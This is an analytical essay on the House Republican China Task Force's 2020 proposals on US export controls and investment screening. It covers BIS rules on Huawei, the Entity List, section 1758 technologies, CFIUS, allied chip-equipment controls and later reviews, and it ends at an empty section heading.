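# The House Republican China Task Force's 2020 proposals on export controls and investment screening

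## The task force and the controls in force in 2020

The China Task Force was a group of fifteen Republican members of the US House of Representatives who spent the summer of 2020 drawing up a programme for competing with China. Michael McCaul of Texas, the senior Republican on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, chaired it. On export controls, the group wanted the Commerce Department to finish listing sensitive new technologies, as Congress had ordered in 2018. It also wanted the department to refuse, as a rule, sales of American technology to companies the Pentagon had tied to the Chinese military, and to assume that any civilian product with a military use would reach that military once in China. On investment, it wanted the United States to screen Chinese buyers more closely, keep a formal list of countries whose investors would face extra scrutiny, and help allies set up their own screening.

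Republicans held a minority of House seats and could not pass the task force's proposals alone. The programme still mattered, partly because many of its bills had Democratic backing. According to a House Republican aide in Roll Call's *House GOP's China Task Force offers plenty of bipartisan proposals* (2020), it contained 180 legislative proposals, a third of which had already passed one chamber. The proposals on export controls and investment depended less on legislation. The China Task Force (2020) listed ten of them together in its chapter on economics and energy. Six are requests to the executive branch, and only one names a bill for Congress to pass. These proposals mattered because a Republican president was in office and his departments could carry out most of them by changing regulations.

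### Members, briefings and versions

House Republican leader Kevin McCarthy announced the task force on 7 May 2020. Besides McCaul, he named Jim Banks (Indiana), Andy Barr (Kentucky), Liz Cheney (Wyoming), John Curtis (Utah), Mike Gallagher (Wisconsin), Anthony Gonzalez (Ohio), John Joyce (Pennsylvania), Adam Kinzinger (Illinois), Darin LaHood (Illinois), Guy Reschenthaler (Pennsylvania), Denver Riggleman (Virginia), Elise Stefanik (New York), Chris Stewart (Utah) and Michael Waltz (Florida). The agenda included export controls and investment screening from the first day, along with Chinese influence in American universities and in the United States generally (Axios, *House Republicans announce new China task force without Democrats*, 2020).

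The fifteen members came from eleven House committees. They held more than 60 briefings and heard from over 130 people, including officials from administrations of both parties, business executives and ambassadors. Most of these sessions were private or dealt with classified material, so the China Task Force (2020) cited public sources where it could. Readers therefore cannot always trace a recommendation to the testimony behind it.

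McCaul delivered the report to McCarthy on 30 September 2020, less than five weeks before the presidential election. A second version is dated 6 November, three days after the vote. Both contain 82 key findings and more than 400 recommendations. The November version also makes minor corrections to the earlier one, in which the timeline mislabels the American consulate that China closed in Chengdu as an "embassy".

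### Why no Democrat joined

The two parties gave different accounts of why Democrats did not join the task force, and Republicans differed on when the Democrats had refused. McCarthy told reporters in May that he had worked with Democratic leaders for more than a year on a committee with equal numbers from each party. The Hill's *McCarthy unveils new GOP-led China task force* quotes him as saying that the two sides had got as far as naming members before the Democrats pulled out "a few months ago". McCaul's covering letter of September puts the refusal in May and says that Democratic leaders had dismissed the effort as "a diversion". He also wrote that the task force invited every House member to present ideas in July and that only Republicans came.

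McCaul did not say who had called it a diversion. Nancy Pelosi, the Democratic Speaker of the House, used the word on 14 May 2020. The Hill's *Pelosi* (2020) shows that she was talking about President Trump's attacks on China over the coronavirus, not the task force. McCaul may have had her remark in mind, but she made it about three months after the withdrawal, which Axios dated to February.

The Democrats' reasons are known second-hand, from the Washington Post columnist Josh Rogin. His sources said that Democrats first disagreed over who would sit on the committee, then decided to stay out altogether because the pandemic had made China too partisan a subject. A senior Democratic aide told the Post that the party accepted the need to hold China to account but would not help the administration find a "scapegoat for its utter failure". The concern about partisanship had some basis, since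 Trump was by then blaming China for the pandemic almost daily and trying to tie his opponent, Joe Biden, to Beijing. Democrats continued to work on China elsewhere. Bloomberg's *Congressional Reports Recommend Stiffer Response to China's Rise* reported that, on the day McCaul's group released its report, the House Intelligence Committee, led by the Democrat Adam Schiff and including members of both parties, published a review that found serious gaps in American intelligence on China.

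### How an export licence works

An export licence is government permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues licences for dual-use items, which are goods, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. It also writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which set out when an exporter needs a licence. Sharing controlled technical data with a foreign customer is also an export, whether an engineer emails it or explains it over the telephone.

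Whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item, its destination, its recipient and how the recipient will use it. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) publishes a Commerce Control List that gives each class of controlled item a code and the reasons for controlling it. An exporter whose item and destination call for a licence can apply to BIS or use a licence exception, a standing permission to ship without applying if the sale meets stated conditions. Licences typically last four years, according to BIS's *Elimination of License Exception Civil End Users (CIV)* (2020), and can cover future sales as well as the first.

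As BIS explained in the Federal Register (2020), American items can remain under the regulations wherever they are, so a German firm may need the US government's permission to resell an American machine to China. Foreign-made goods can also come under the regulations if they contain more than a set percentage of controlled American parts or software, or if they fall under the foreign direct product rule. That rule extends American controls to certain goods made abroad with American technology or software, even if the goods contain nothing American. Most of the legal activity in 2020 concerned this rule.

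The Entity List restricts exports by recipient instead of by item. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses it to name foreign companies, institutions and people who may receive specified items only under a licence. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury decides who is on it. To add a name, the committee needs "specific and articulable facts" giving reasonable cause to believe that the party has acted against American national security or foreign policy interests, or may well do so. According to BIS's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), adding a name takes a majority vote but removing one takes a unanimous vote, so a single department can block a removal.

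Listing a company is much narrower than banning trade with it. The list restricts what may be supplied to the company, but American firms can still buy from it, and foreign suppliers can still sell it anything the American regulations don't cover. BIS can also grant licences for restricted sales, although for many it applies a presumption of denial, meaning it refuses unless the applicant shows why it should agree. The restrictions apply to the names on the list, which is why BIS kept adding Huawei affiliates one by one.

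### The two laws of 2018

BIS takes its powers from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), which Trump signed on 13 August 2018 as part of the annual defence bill. Before then, the agency relied on a 1979 statute whose rules the president kept in force through emergency powers. ECRA gave the controls a permanent legal basis and left the existing regulations in place. It also exempted BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and take comments first, so the agency can change the rules immediately, as it did in 2020.

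Section 1758 of ECRA also requires the government to identify and control emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. Two years after the law passed, the task force complained that the government had no list of these technologies.

The gap affected investment screening too. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS), a Treasury-led group of agencies, reviews foreign investments for security risks and can recommend that the president block one. Until 2018 it could review only deals that would give a foreign investor control of an American business. The Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act (FIRRMA), which Congress passed that year, extended its authority to certain non-controlling stakes in businesses dealing in critical technologies, critical infrastructure or sensitive personal data, and to some purchases of property near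 sensitive government sites.

The two laws are connected because export controls help determine which technologies count as critical in CFIUS reviews. Suppose a Chinese fund wants a minority stake in an American start-up that has developed a new kind of sensor. The start-up runs no infrastructure and holds no personal data, so CFIUS can review the deal only if the sensor counts as a critical technology. If BIS has not yet put the sensor on a control list, the deal may escape review. The China Task Force made this point in support of its demand that BIS finish listing such technologies.

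### From Huawei's listing to the rules of August 2020

BIS added Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment and phones, to the Entity List on 16 May 2019, along with 68 affiliates outside the United States. It cited as its main example a 13-count indictment in New York, in which prosecutors accused Huawei of supplying American goods and services to Iran without permission. BIS applied a presumption of denial to licence applications and removed nearly all licence exceptions. It listed the affiliates because it expected Huawei to use them to evade the controls.

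Within days BIS eased the restrictions with a temporary general licence, which let American companies keep supporting Huawei networks and phones already in use and exchange information about security flaws while customers looked for other suppliers. Commenters told BIS that as many as a quarter of America's rural carriers used Huawei equipment. BIS added 46 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List in August 2019 but kept extending the temporary licence, for the last time to 13 August 2020, according to BIS's *Temporary General License* (2020).

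The next changes applied well beyond Huawei. In late April 2020 BIS widened its controls on exports for military uses and military users in China, Russia and Venezuela. On 28 April it also issued a rule abolishing the Civil End Users exception, which had let exporters send certain items controlled for national security reasons to civilian customers in China and other countries of concern without a license. Both changes took effect on 29 June.

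The Bureau of Industry and Security's reasoning for ending the exception was similar to the task force's. The bureau argued that civilian and military technology were merging in the countries the exception covered, so exporters could no longer tell where their products would end up. It cited export data, the countries' published strategies and enforcement cases in which supposedly civilian buyers had passed goods to the military. But it also acknowledged that many governments align civilian and defence research for ordinary economic reasons, and it chose to review each sale before shipment. The task force's proposal goes much further, because officials would presume that every dual-use export to China would be diverted to military use.

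On 15 May 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rewrote the foreign direct product rule to cover chips designed by Huawei. On 17 August it extended the rule to chips designed by other companies and added another 38 Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, bringing the total to 153, including Huawei itself. According to BIS's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), it also let the temporary licence lapse, keeping only the permission for security research. The task force endorsed both the spring changes and the rewritten foreign direct product rule as "necessary responses" to Chinese policy, so its recommendations add to these controls.

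### One chip under three sets of rules

For example, HiSilicon, one of the Huawei affiliates on the Entity List, designs a phone processor. A Taiwanese foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, produces the processor on machines that use American technology and sells it to Huawei.

Before 15 May 2020, the foundry did not need an American licence. Huawei was on the Entity List, but the list restricts only items that fall under the American regulations, and this chip did not. It came from Taiwan, and the American machines used to make it did not count as content because they stayed in the factory. This assumes that the chip contained little or nothing else of American origin. The foreign direct product rule already existed, but whether it applied depended on the American technology involved, the type of product and the country of destination. It covered products controlled for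 national security reasons or on a few military and space lists, which did not include ordinary phone processors.

From 15 May, the same chip did need a licence if the foundry knew it was going to Huawei or a listed affiliate. The regulations now covered the chip because a Huawei affiliate had designed it and equipment essential to making it was the direct product of specified American technology or software. BIS counted testing machines as essential equipment, so replacing only the machines that etch the silicon would not exempt a foundry. Foundries could still ship chips until 14 September if production had begun before 15 May.

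Without a licence, Huawei could still buy a processor that another company had designed for sale to any phone maker, even if the same foundry had made it on the same machines. This put American suppliers at a disadvantage, because they needed a licence to sell Huawei a comparable chip from the United States. Several of the comments that BIS received over the summer pointed out such gaps.

From 17 August it no longer mattered who had designed the chip. The foundry needed a licence for either processor if it knew that the chip would go into anything Huawei made, bought or ordered, or that Huawei was a party to the sale in any role. The regulations treat having reason to know as knowledge, so selling through a middleman did not avoid the requirement. An industry association asked the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to exempt some older kinds of chip, such as radio components made with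 processes several generations behind the most advanced. BIS declined, saying that the government needed to review every transaction. Its one concession was to consider licence applications case by case for chips that could support only 4G or older equipment, while keeping the presumption of denial for anything capable of 5G.

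## Which technologies to control, and who should decide

The Huawei rules of 2020 restricted what one company could buy. The task force also wanted BIS to finish the list of technologies required by section 1758 of ECRA, which would restrict exports of those technologies to any Chinese company. If BIS could not make "substantial and measurable progress", the task force wrote, Congress should consider whether "a different bureau or department" could do the job better. The task force did not set a deadline, define progress or name an alternative to BIS.

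### A small stake and a board seat

The missing list also limited what CFIUS could review, as Hanke (2021) explained in *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*. David Hanke had helped draft FIRRMA as an aide to its Senate sponsor, John Cornyn, and by 2021 he was a lawyer advising investors and companies on CFIUS cases. He testified that CFIUS can review a non-controlling stake in a company that works with a critical technology only if the investor gains a seat or observer's place on the board, a part in decisions about the technology, or access to non-public technical information.

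Suppose a Chinese fund buys 10 percent of a Californian start-up that is developing a new kind of quantum computer, and takes a seat on the board. The seat gives the fund the kind of right that can trigger a CFIUS review, but CFIUS still cannot review the deal if no export control covers the computer. The start-up also would not normally need an export licence to show its new director the designs. If BIS had already put the technology on a control list, CFIUS could review the investment and the start-up would need a licence to share the designs. The parties might also have to notify CFIUS, because a September 2020 rule bases mandatory filing on whether the company would need an export licence to send its technology to the investor.

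Hanke gave a similar example with a state-owned investor, and called it a worst case that might be unlikely. But the general concern had some basis, since a Pentagon study he cited found that Chinese investors took part in 10 to 16 percent of venture deals between 2015 and 2017. The study's headline figure does not show how many of those deals involved technology that was essential to national security but missing from the existing control lists, which is the number needed to measure the gap.

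### The bargain of 2018

Congress had already fought over who should choose the technologies. According to Hanke, the version of FIRRMA that the Senate passed in June 2018 would have let CFIUS judge which further technologies were essential to national security. An earlier draft would also have let it review joint ventures in China through which American companies handed over know-how. Companies with large Chinese operations lobbied against both powers. They were more comfortable with the Commerce Department, which in Hanke's view had worried far less about technology going to China. House negotiators sided with the companies on who should choose the technologies, and Congress gave that job to the export control system. Republicans controlled the House at the time, so the task force was threatening to undo an arrangement its own party's negotiators had helped make.

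Under the U.S. Code, the president leads the process of identifying technologies, together with the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State, and Commerce then writes the controls. Several departments would therefore still have had to agree if BIS's share of the work had moved elsewhere. Congress asked for a "regular, ongoing interagency process" but did not require a single list or set a date for the first results. In the next section of the same act, on exports to embargoed countries, it gave the departments a 270-day deadline.

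### The case for a slower process

ECRA lets BIS issue most rules without consulting the public first, but section 1758 is an exception. The government must take comments and find that a technology is essential to national security. It must also consider how far foreign countries are developing the technology, how controls would affect its development in the United States, and whether controls would do much to stop its spread. The law firm Akin Gump, in *Commerce Gives Industry 30 Days to Provide Comments Regarding Possible Export Controls*, presented this "regular-order" process as the replacement for the CFIUS power over ventures abroad.

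Lawyers still worried about speed. In *The Export Control Reform Act and Possible New Controls*, the law firm Akin Gump urged companies in fields from driverless vehicles to microelectronics to start preparing comments before BIS had asked for any. It expected a comment period "short relative to the complexity and the significance of the issue". BIS published its first notice in November 2018, naming 14 broad fields, and received more than 200 comments. The technology think tank ITIF (2018) told BIS that it needed to keep several issues distinct, including a technology's value to America's adversaries.

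The breadth of those 14 fields helps explain the concern. Once the government identifies a technology under section 1758, Commerce must, with some exceptions, require a licence to export it to any country under an American arms embargo, including China. BIS therefore cannot list a technology solely to let CFIUS review investments in it. If BIS listed machine learning as a whole, CFIUS could examine a Chinese stake in almost any American AI start-up, but American companies would also need licences to share routine, unpublished know-how with Chinese customers, research partners and employees. Commerce may exempt finished products that a company sells to all its customers, which would reduce the burden, but not for firms whose business depends on joint development.

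Hanke proposed letting CFIUS decide for itself which technologies justified reviewing an investment, as in the Senate's 2018 bill, so that BIS could keep its export controls narrow. This looks like a better way to close the investment gap than the task force's threat to move the duty of listing technologies to another department, which would have faced the same choice between a list too narrow for CFIUS and one too broad for exporters.

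The other main objection is to controls the United States imposes alone. If Washington stops an American company from selling China an etching machine, and a Japanese company makes one just as good, the Chinese factory will buy the Japanese machine. China loses little, and the American company loses revenue it could have spent on its next product. The China Task Force accepted this reasoning for trade as a whole, rejecting complete decoupling from China because "other countries will simply take the U.S. place in the market". Hanke likewise thought controls agreed with other countries were better in most respects, mainly because American firms would then compete on equal terms.

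The strength of the objection depends on who else sells the product. It is strong for software that dozens of countries can write, but much weaker for advanced chipmaking if American allies act together, because a handful of them supply nearly everything that China cannot make itself.

### H.R. 8329 and the allies that make chip equipment

To address the problem of foreign sellers, the task force wanted quick agreements among the few countries that make a given technology. Governments normally coordinate export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose 42 members include Russia. The members adopt a common control list by consensus, so any one of them can veto an addition, and each decides for itself which sales to license. The task force considered this process too slow and too uneven.

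The task force asked Congress to pass H.R. 8329, which McCaul had introduced nine days before the report came out. The bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Revitalizing Multilateral Export Control Diplomacy for Critical Technologies Act* (2020), would have given Commerce 180 days to identify the machines, design tools and technical data used to make chips with features of 45 nanometres or smaller. Officials would meanwhile have sought an agreement with allies to keep these items from embargoed countries. Once an agreement took effect, Commerce would have had 30 days to add the items to its control list, with a presumption against granting any licence for those countries. The bill also authorised $2 billion for joint research with allies that joined the agreement, and referred to developing other markets to make up for lost sales.

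If no agreement was in place after a year, the president would have had to certify that controls were not in the national security interest or order Commerce to impose them unilaterally. McCaul wanted to try allies first because of the risk from foreign sellers, but he would not wait for them indefinitely. Chipmakers had been producing 45-nanometre chips since the late 2000s, so the bill would have covered equipment for making fairly ordinary chips as well as the most advanced ones.

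H.R. 8329, the *Revitalizing Multilateral Export Control Diplomacy for Critical Technologies Act* (2020), never got a vote. LegiScan lists one sponsor, a referral to the Foreign Affairs Committee and no further action. The executive branch pursued much the same idea anyway. Mike Pompeo, Trump's secretary of state, reportedly lobbied the Dutch government to restrict sales of chip equipment to China. In January 2023 the Biden administration reached a deal with the Netherlands and Japan to align controls on advanced equipment, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which McCaul chaired by then. Three months earlier, the United States had restricted exports of AI chips to China on its own.

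The contrast with Wassenaar supports the task force. At their meeting in December 2022, Wassenaar's members agreed on little beyond grammatical changes, and Kevin Wolf, a former senior BIS official, guessed that Russia had vetoed the rest. A month later, the United States, the Netherlands and Japan reached a deal on chip equipment. Chip equipment is a favourable case, however, because so few countries make it. McCaul's committee was still calling for similar agreements on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology, where more countries have capable firms. A deal among governments also does not by itself show that Chinese factories went without the machines. Showing that would require figures on what Dutch and Japanese companies shipped to China afterwards, and under what licences.

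### What BIS put on the list

The complaint about the missing list was partly correct but overstated. BIS had not produced the broad inventory that FIRRMA's drafters expected, and it made clear that it did not intend to, preferring to issue narrow controls on specific items as they became ready. In January 2020 it issued one on software that automates the analysis of geospatial imagery, which Hanke believed was still its only unilateral emerging-technology control as of September 2021. In its annual report for 2020, BIS counted 36 more emerging technologies, most of which it had controlled through Wassenaar or the Australia Group, a body that coordinates controls on materials for chemical and biological weapons.

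The reliance on international bodies was a weakness. A control can take two or three years to pass through Wassenaar, and a start-up may have sold a stake to a foreign investor long before then. Staff of the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (2021), which advises Congress, warned in a passage Hanke quotes that the delay was hampering CFIUS. BIS had a quicker route for urgent cases, because Section 1758 also allows interim controls, including notifying a company directly that it needs a licence.

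The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved even more slowly on foundational technologies. Less than five weeks before the task force reported, it was still asking the public how to define them. It proposed to look at items that it controlled only for anti-terrorism reasons or did not list at all. BIS received several dozen comments, but a year later it had imposed no controls based on them.

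In May 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped trying to separate emerging from foundational technologies. It announced the change in *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposed rule on four marine toxins, and said it would call technology in either category a "Section 1758 technology". The toxins were hard to classify. They occur naturally and scientists already knew of them, so they could be called foundational, but new ways of synthesising and collecting them could count as emerging. BIS admitted that sorting technologies into categories had "sometimes delayed the imposition of controls", and it saw no reason to continue because the law neither defined the terms nor treated them differently. Morrison Foerster's *Commerce Department Plan to Nix "Emerging" and "Foundational" Technologies Distinction* pointed out that companies waiting for a definition might now never get one.

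McCaul's committee objected that Congress had chosen the words deliberately. It said "emerging" meant technologies that had never been on the control list, while "foundational" meant older ones that BIS had removed and might need to put back. Hanke's account of the drafting is broadly similar, so the distinction had a purpose. But Congress left it out of the statute, and BIS can fairly say that it spent nearly four years trying to apply undefined terms. The change made no difference to CFIUS, because any technology listed under section 1758 counts as critical. As a lawyers' note on JD Supra explained, BIS no longer had to label an item "emerging" to alert investors that they might have to file.

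The toxins also show how a unilateral control could become an international one. BIS proposed to act alone, but Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Sends Marine Toxins Final Rule to OMB* (2022) reported that by December 2022 the final rule had gone to the White House budget office under a title about implementing Australia Group decisions. In April 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) proposed a control on automated peptide synthesizers, which assemble short chains of amino acids. These are sensible precautions against biological weapons, but they hardly affect the AI and quantum start-ups that had worried FIRRMA's drafters.

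### McCaul's review of BIS

McCaul returned to the subject as committee chairman when he published a 90-day review of BIS in the winter of 2023–24. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's press release, *McCaul Releases 90-Day Review Report of Commerce Department's BIS*, he blamed BIS for a "virtually unrestricted flow" of technology to companies under Communist Party control. The committee reported that nearly 98 percent of exports to China of items on the Commerce Control List in 2020 went without a licence. It also complained that BIS had still not issued any foundational technology controls. BIS had stopped using that label, so any new controls would not have counted as foundational.

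The 98 percent figure is not an approval rate. It covers items that exporters lawfully shipped without a licence, either because they could use an exception or because the item did not need a licence for China. Some items, for example, are on the list only for anti-terrorism reasons, and those controls do not generally apply to China. The figure therefore reflects how little the rules required more than how officials judged individual sales. But BIS writes the rules, so the figure still supports the charge that the agency left most of this trade unexamined.

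Committee staff argued that stricter rules would cost little because licensed exports to China came to $1.5 billion in 2021, about 1 percent of American exports there. That figure excludes goods shipped without a licence, which by the staff's own account made up nearly all the trade in listed items. New controls under section 1758 would apply to products that companies had been selling freely, so the $1.5 billion is a poor guide to the cost of a broad list.

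The committee's evidence on disputes between departments came from BIS itself. When Commerce, Defense, State and Energy disagree about a licence, the application goes to an Operating Committee chaired by a BIS official. The chair decides alone, except on certain jet engine technology and communications satellites, where the majority decides. A department that objects has five days to appeal to a higher panel, which decides by vote.

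| Fiscal year | Licences sent to the Operating Committee | Decided without consensus | Decided against the majority of departments | Appealed to the higher panel |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 336 | 112 | 18 | 17 |
| 2018 | 326 | 121 | 19 | 26 |
| 2019 | 380 | 179 | 23 | 18 |

Decisions without consensus rose by 60 percent in two years, which the committee took as a sign that Commerce might be abusing its position. But the share in which the chair overruled the majority fell from 16 percent to 13 percent. This happened about 20 times a year, at an agency that processed more than 41,000 applications in fiscal 2021. The totals do not separate China from other destinations, or show whether the chair overruled the majority to approve sales or to refuse them. The committee replied that five days was too short to prepare an appeal in a complicated case, so there might have been more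 disagreement than the small numbers suggested, which is plausible but not established by the figures alone.

BIS decides whether a product falls under a control at all, and other departments cannot appeal its rulings. In a less prominent complaint, officials told McCaul's staff that BIS routinely ignored their advice on these rulings. If that is right, the Defense Department may never see a sale that it would have opposed. But the claim rests on unnamed officials. *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*, published by the trade newsletter WTTL, notes that the review drew extensively on Stephen Coonen, a former Pentagon export control official and a strong critic of BIS, for other points.

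BIS officials attributed their slow work to their workload. Matt Borman, a senior official, said his staff spent "100 percent" of their time on Russia sanctions, another 100 percent on China and the same again on everything else. McCaul's own evidence partly supports his account. A former official recalled one employee proficient in Mandarin, and at one point only one apparently knew how to operate the system for publishing rules. The committee blamed BIS for not hiring the right people. Whoever was at fault, an agency that short of staff would have struggled with section 1758 even if it had no interest in promoting exports.

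### Moving BIS or strengthening it

Despite its criticism, the review did not repeat the 2020 suggestion to give the duty to another department. It recommended deciding disputed licences by majority vote and requiring applications to be referred to the departments concerned. In July 2024 McCaul's committee advanced a bill that he and Ann Wagner had introduced to give security-minded agencies a "fair say", according to Export Compliance Daily's *House Panel Advances Bills on Gun Export Controls, Entity List* (2024). McCaul evidently still thought BIS worth strengthening, since he also sponsored the ENFORCE Act, which would have given it more power over exports of AI systems. The committee approved that bill by 43 votes to 3, according to MeriTalk.

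The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission went further. Its *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2025 Recommendations* (2025) urged Congress to consider merging BIS with the Treasury's sanctions office and the Pentagon's technology security agency, among others. The new body would report to one cabinet official or the president and would not have to work through the usual interagency process. The commission expected this to take years, so it also asked Congress to give BIS an intelligence unit and reward whistleblowers in the meantime. Congress passed a more modest law in August 2025, which requires Commerce to report every year on licence applications for embargoed countries, according to IPWatchdog's *New Law Requires Commerce to Report on Export of Key Tech* (2025). McCaul had waited more than two years for some of the licensing data he requested in November 2020.

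The White House and other departments can also take over policy without moving BIS. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (November 2026) stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written a rule that the bureau was issuing.

None of these changes explains why the section 1758 list took so long. McCaul's committee pointed out that both the Trump and Biden White Houses had published lists of critical and emerging technologies, so the work was clearly possible. BIS itself named 14 broad fields within months of the law's passage, but the hard part was turning a field such as AI into a definition precise enough for an exporter to follow and a court to enforce. In its *Blueprint for Action* (2021), the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence wanted BIS to consult outside technical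 experts on every such rule and make more use of government-funded research centres. BIS now has a division for this work, which assesses how mature a technology is and whether foreign suppliers offer it (BIS, *Emerging Technology Division*).

The most useful evidence would be the record of the interagency process. Section 1758 requires Commerce to report on the results of that process to Congress and CFIUS at least every 180 days. Those reports and the minutes behind them could show which department proposed each technology, who objected and how long each stage took. If Defense proposed well-defined technologies and Commerce held them back to protect sales, the task force was right to want the duty moved. If the departments agreed on the danger but could not write a workable definition, or chose together to wait for allies, another department would have met the same delays. On the public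 evidence, the second explanation seems more likely for most of the list, given the undefined terms, the double purpose and the thin staffing. It does not excuse BIS for making so little use of the interim controls the law allowed.

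## Restricting Huawei and other Chinese companies

BIS can restrict particular buyers, which avoids the difficulty of defining a technology, and the China Task Force (2020) wanted it to do so much more widely. The task force asked the Commerce Department to enforce the 2020 rules strictly against Huawei, other companies on the Entity List and participants in Military-Civil Fusion, the Chinese policy of joining civilian industry and research to military development. It wanted every company on a Pentagon list of June 2020, and any the Pentagon named later, to go on the Entity List under a presumption of denial. It also called for tighter controls on Chinese organisations that support mass surveillance. Its broadest proposal was that officials should presume that any dual-use item sent to China, whoever the buyer, "can and will be diverted" to the military.

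The Pentagon's list named Huawei and 19 other companies. A Pentagon spokesperson quoted by the China Task Force had described the list as a tool to help companies, investors and universities check potential partners. The proposal to add these companies to the Entity List automatically would have turned that tool into something close to a ban on sales to them. It would also have weakened a safeguard. The committee that runs the Entity List needs specific facts about each company before adding it, and automatic listing would leave the committee little to decide.

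### Why a buyer's promise may not hold

American officials often rely on a buyer's written promise about how it will use a product and who else may have it. Suppose a Chinese carmaker buys an American machine tool and promises to make only car parts with it, but two years later a missile institute asks for the machine. The task force argued that a Chinese company could not refuse such a request, so even companies acting in good faith had "no credible ability to safeguard licensed technology".

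McCaul's later review of BIS, published by the House Foreign Affairs Committee, described a conflict between Chinese and American law. Chinese law, including the National Intelligence Law of 2017, may require a carmaker to hand over a machine that American law forbids it to transfer. American officials would also struggle to discover the transfer. Nazak Nikakhtar, a former acting head of BIS, said this mattered because export controls are "based entirely on trust" that the buyer will not pass the item on.

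The review cited several failures. BIS added Phytium, a Chinese supercomputing company involved in weapons programmes, to the Entity List only after the Washington Post exposed the problem. A state-owned institute imported Intel and Nvidia chips for China's top nuclear weapons laboratory. More recently, the Washington think tank FDD (2026) noted that the robot maker Unitree had acknowledged receiving funding from sources connected to the Chinese military.

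These cases show that military-linked organisations obtain American technology and that BIS sometimes finds out late, but not how often civilian buyers pass it on. The Chinese state may be able to demand a carmaker's machine but have no use for it, and a laboratory that wants ordinary processors can look for a reseller. The task force's reasoning is strongest for scarce equipment with an obvious military use and much weaker for "any dual-use item", a category that includes many pumps, sensors and machine tools.

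### The objections from industry

The chip industry's main argument was that sales to China pay for American research. When BIS extended its Huawei rules on 17 August 2020, the Semiconductor Industry Association warned of "significant disruption" in its *SIA Statement on Export Control Rule Changes* (2020) and accused the administration of abandoning a narrower approach. The association had responded more mildly in May, when it said the first version of the rule seemed less damaging than some of the alternatives.

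SEMI (2020), which represents makers of chip equipment and materials, said the May rule had already cost $17 million in sales of American products to companies unrelated to Huawei. The rule gave foreign chipmakers a reason to avoid American equipment even if Huawei was not yet a customer, because owning that equipment could restrict their future sales. SEMI expected the August rule to make this worse, reducing the revenue that pays for research and encouraging rivals to develop substitutes.

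SEMI gave no method for its estimate, and $17 million is tiny for an industry in which American chip companies alone sold $193 billion of products in 2019. But the estimate covered only about two months under the narrower rule, and customers take years to replace equipment. The larger uncertainty is how much of the Chinese market American companies would have kept without controls. China had been trying to replace foreign suppliers since at least 2015, when it announced its Made in China 2025 plan. If it would have succeeded anyway, some of the losses would have happened later even without the controls.

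Another problem with the presumption of diversion is that it treats harmless and dangerous buyers alike. A hospital and a weapons institute seeking the same specialised pump would start from the same position. A company that had welcomed American inspectors for years would get no credit for it, so it would have less reason to admit them next time. The task force did not say that officials should refuse every application, but a later review by McCaul's committee came close. It recommended a policy of denial for all exports to China of items controlled for national security reasons, according to the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

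A presumption that buyers can rebut, limited to technologies of clear military value, would address most of the concern about Military-Civil Fusion at a lower cost. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* (2025) models what American chipmakers would lose if controls led to a complete break with the Chinese market. Such a break would be a much bigger shock than losing Huawei, but it is the relevant scenario for a presumption that covers every Chinese customer.

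### Huawei's fall and recovery

Huawei's revenue reached a record 891 billion yuan in 2020, partly because the tightest rules took effect late in the year and the company had stockpiled chips. In 2021 revenue fell by more than a quarter, to about 637 billion yuan. Revenue from the consumer division, which sells phones, roughly halved to 243 billion yuan. Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, expected phone revenue alone to drop by at least $30 billion to $40 billion that year, according to a headline in the Deccan Herald.

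Some of those sales moved to another Chinese company, Honor, the cheaper phone brand that Huawei sold to a state-led consortium in November 2020. After the sale, Honor could buy American technology that Huawei could not. McCaul and 13 other task force members called the sale an evasion and asked the Commerce Department to add Honor to the Entity List, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *McCaul, China Task Force Members Ask for Honor Device Co* (2021). Huawei's own figures therefore overstate the damage to China's phone industry.

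Huawei has since regained nearly all the lost revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that it grew by 22 percent in 2024, with successes in phones, electric cars and chips. Huawei (2026) put its 2025 revenue at 880.9 billion yuan, about 1 percent below the 2020 record before adjusting for inflation. It spent 192.3 billion yuan on research and development in 2025, or 21.8 percent of revenue, up from about 142 billion in 2020. The increase is consistent with industry's warning that controls would spur Chinese research, but it also means Huawei now spends far more on research to earn about the same revenue.

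Huawei's chips recovered less completely. In October 2020, it launched a phone with a processor that the Taiwanese foundry TSMC had made with a 5-nanometre process. After losing access to TSMC, Huawei had no comparable replacement until August 2023, when it released the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, made that phone's processor with a 7-nanometre process, a generation behind the one TSMC had used for Huawei three years earlier. Apple began selling phones with 3-nanometre processors the following month.

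Huawei also makes AI chips, called Ascend. Huawei's chairman, Liang Hua, said that developers had trained 43 leading large models on them and adapted more than 200 open-source models to run on them, according to CnTechPost's *Huawei's 2025 revenue exceeds $127.6 billion* (2026). Some developers can therefore use Ascend chips instead of American ones. The number of models does not show how many chips Huawei can produce, or how much more computing time and electricity the chips need than American ones. Reuters' *Huawei 2025 Revenue Growth Barely a Tenth of 2024* (2026) reported that the 2020 restrictions were still hurting the company, whose revenue growth had slowed to 2.2 percent and whose cloud revenue had fallen.

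The figures suggest that the controls set Huawei back several years in chips and phones but did not remove it as a competitor. Revenue is also an imperfect measure of success, since the controls were meant to protect national security. In a letter from the House Foreign Affairs Committee (2023), even McCaul, who wanted much stricter licensing, credited BIS with curbing Huawei's drive to dominate 5G networks.

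### Effects on American suppliers

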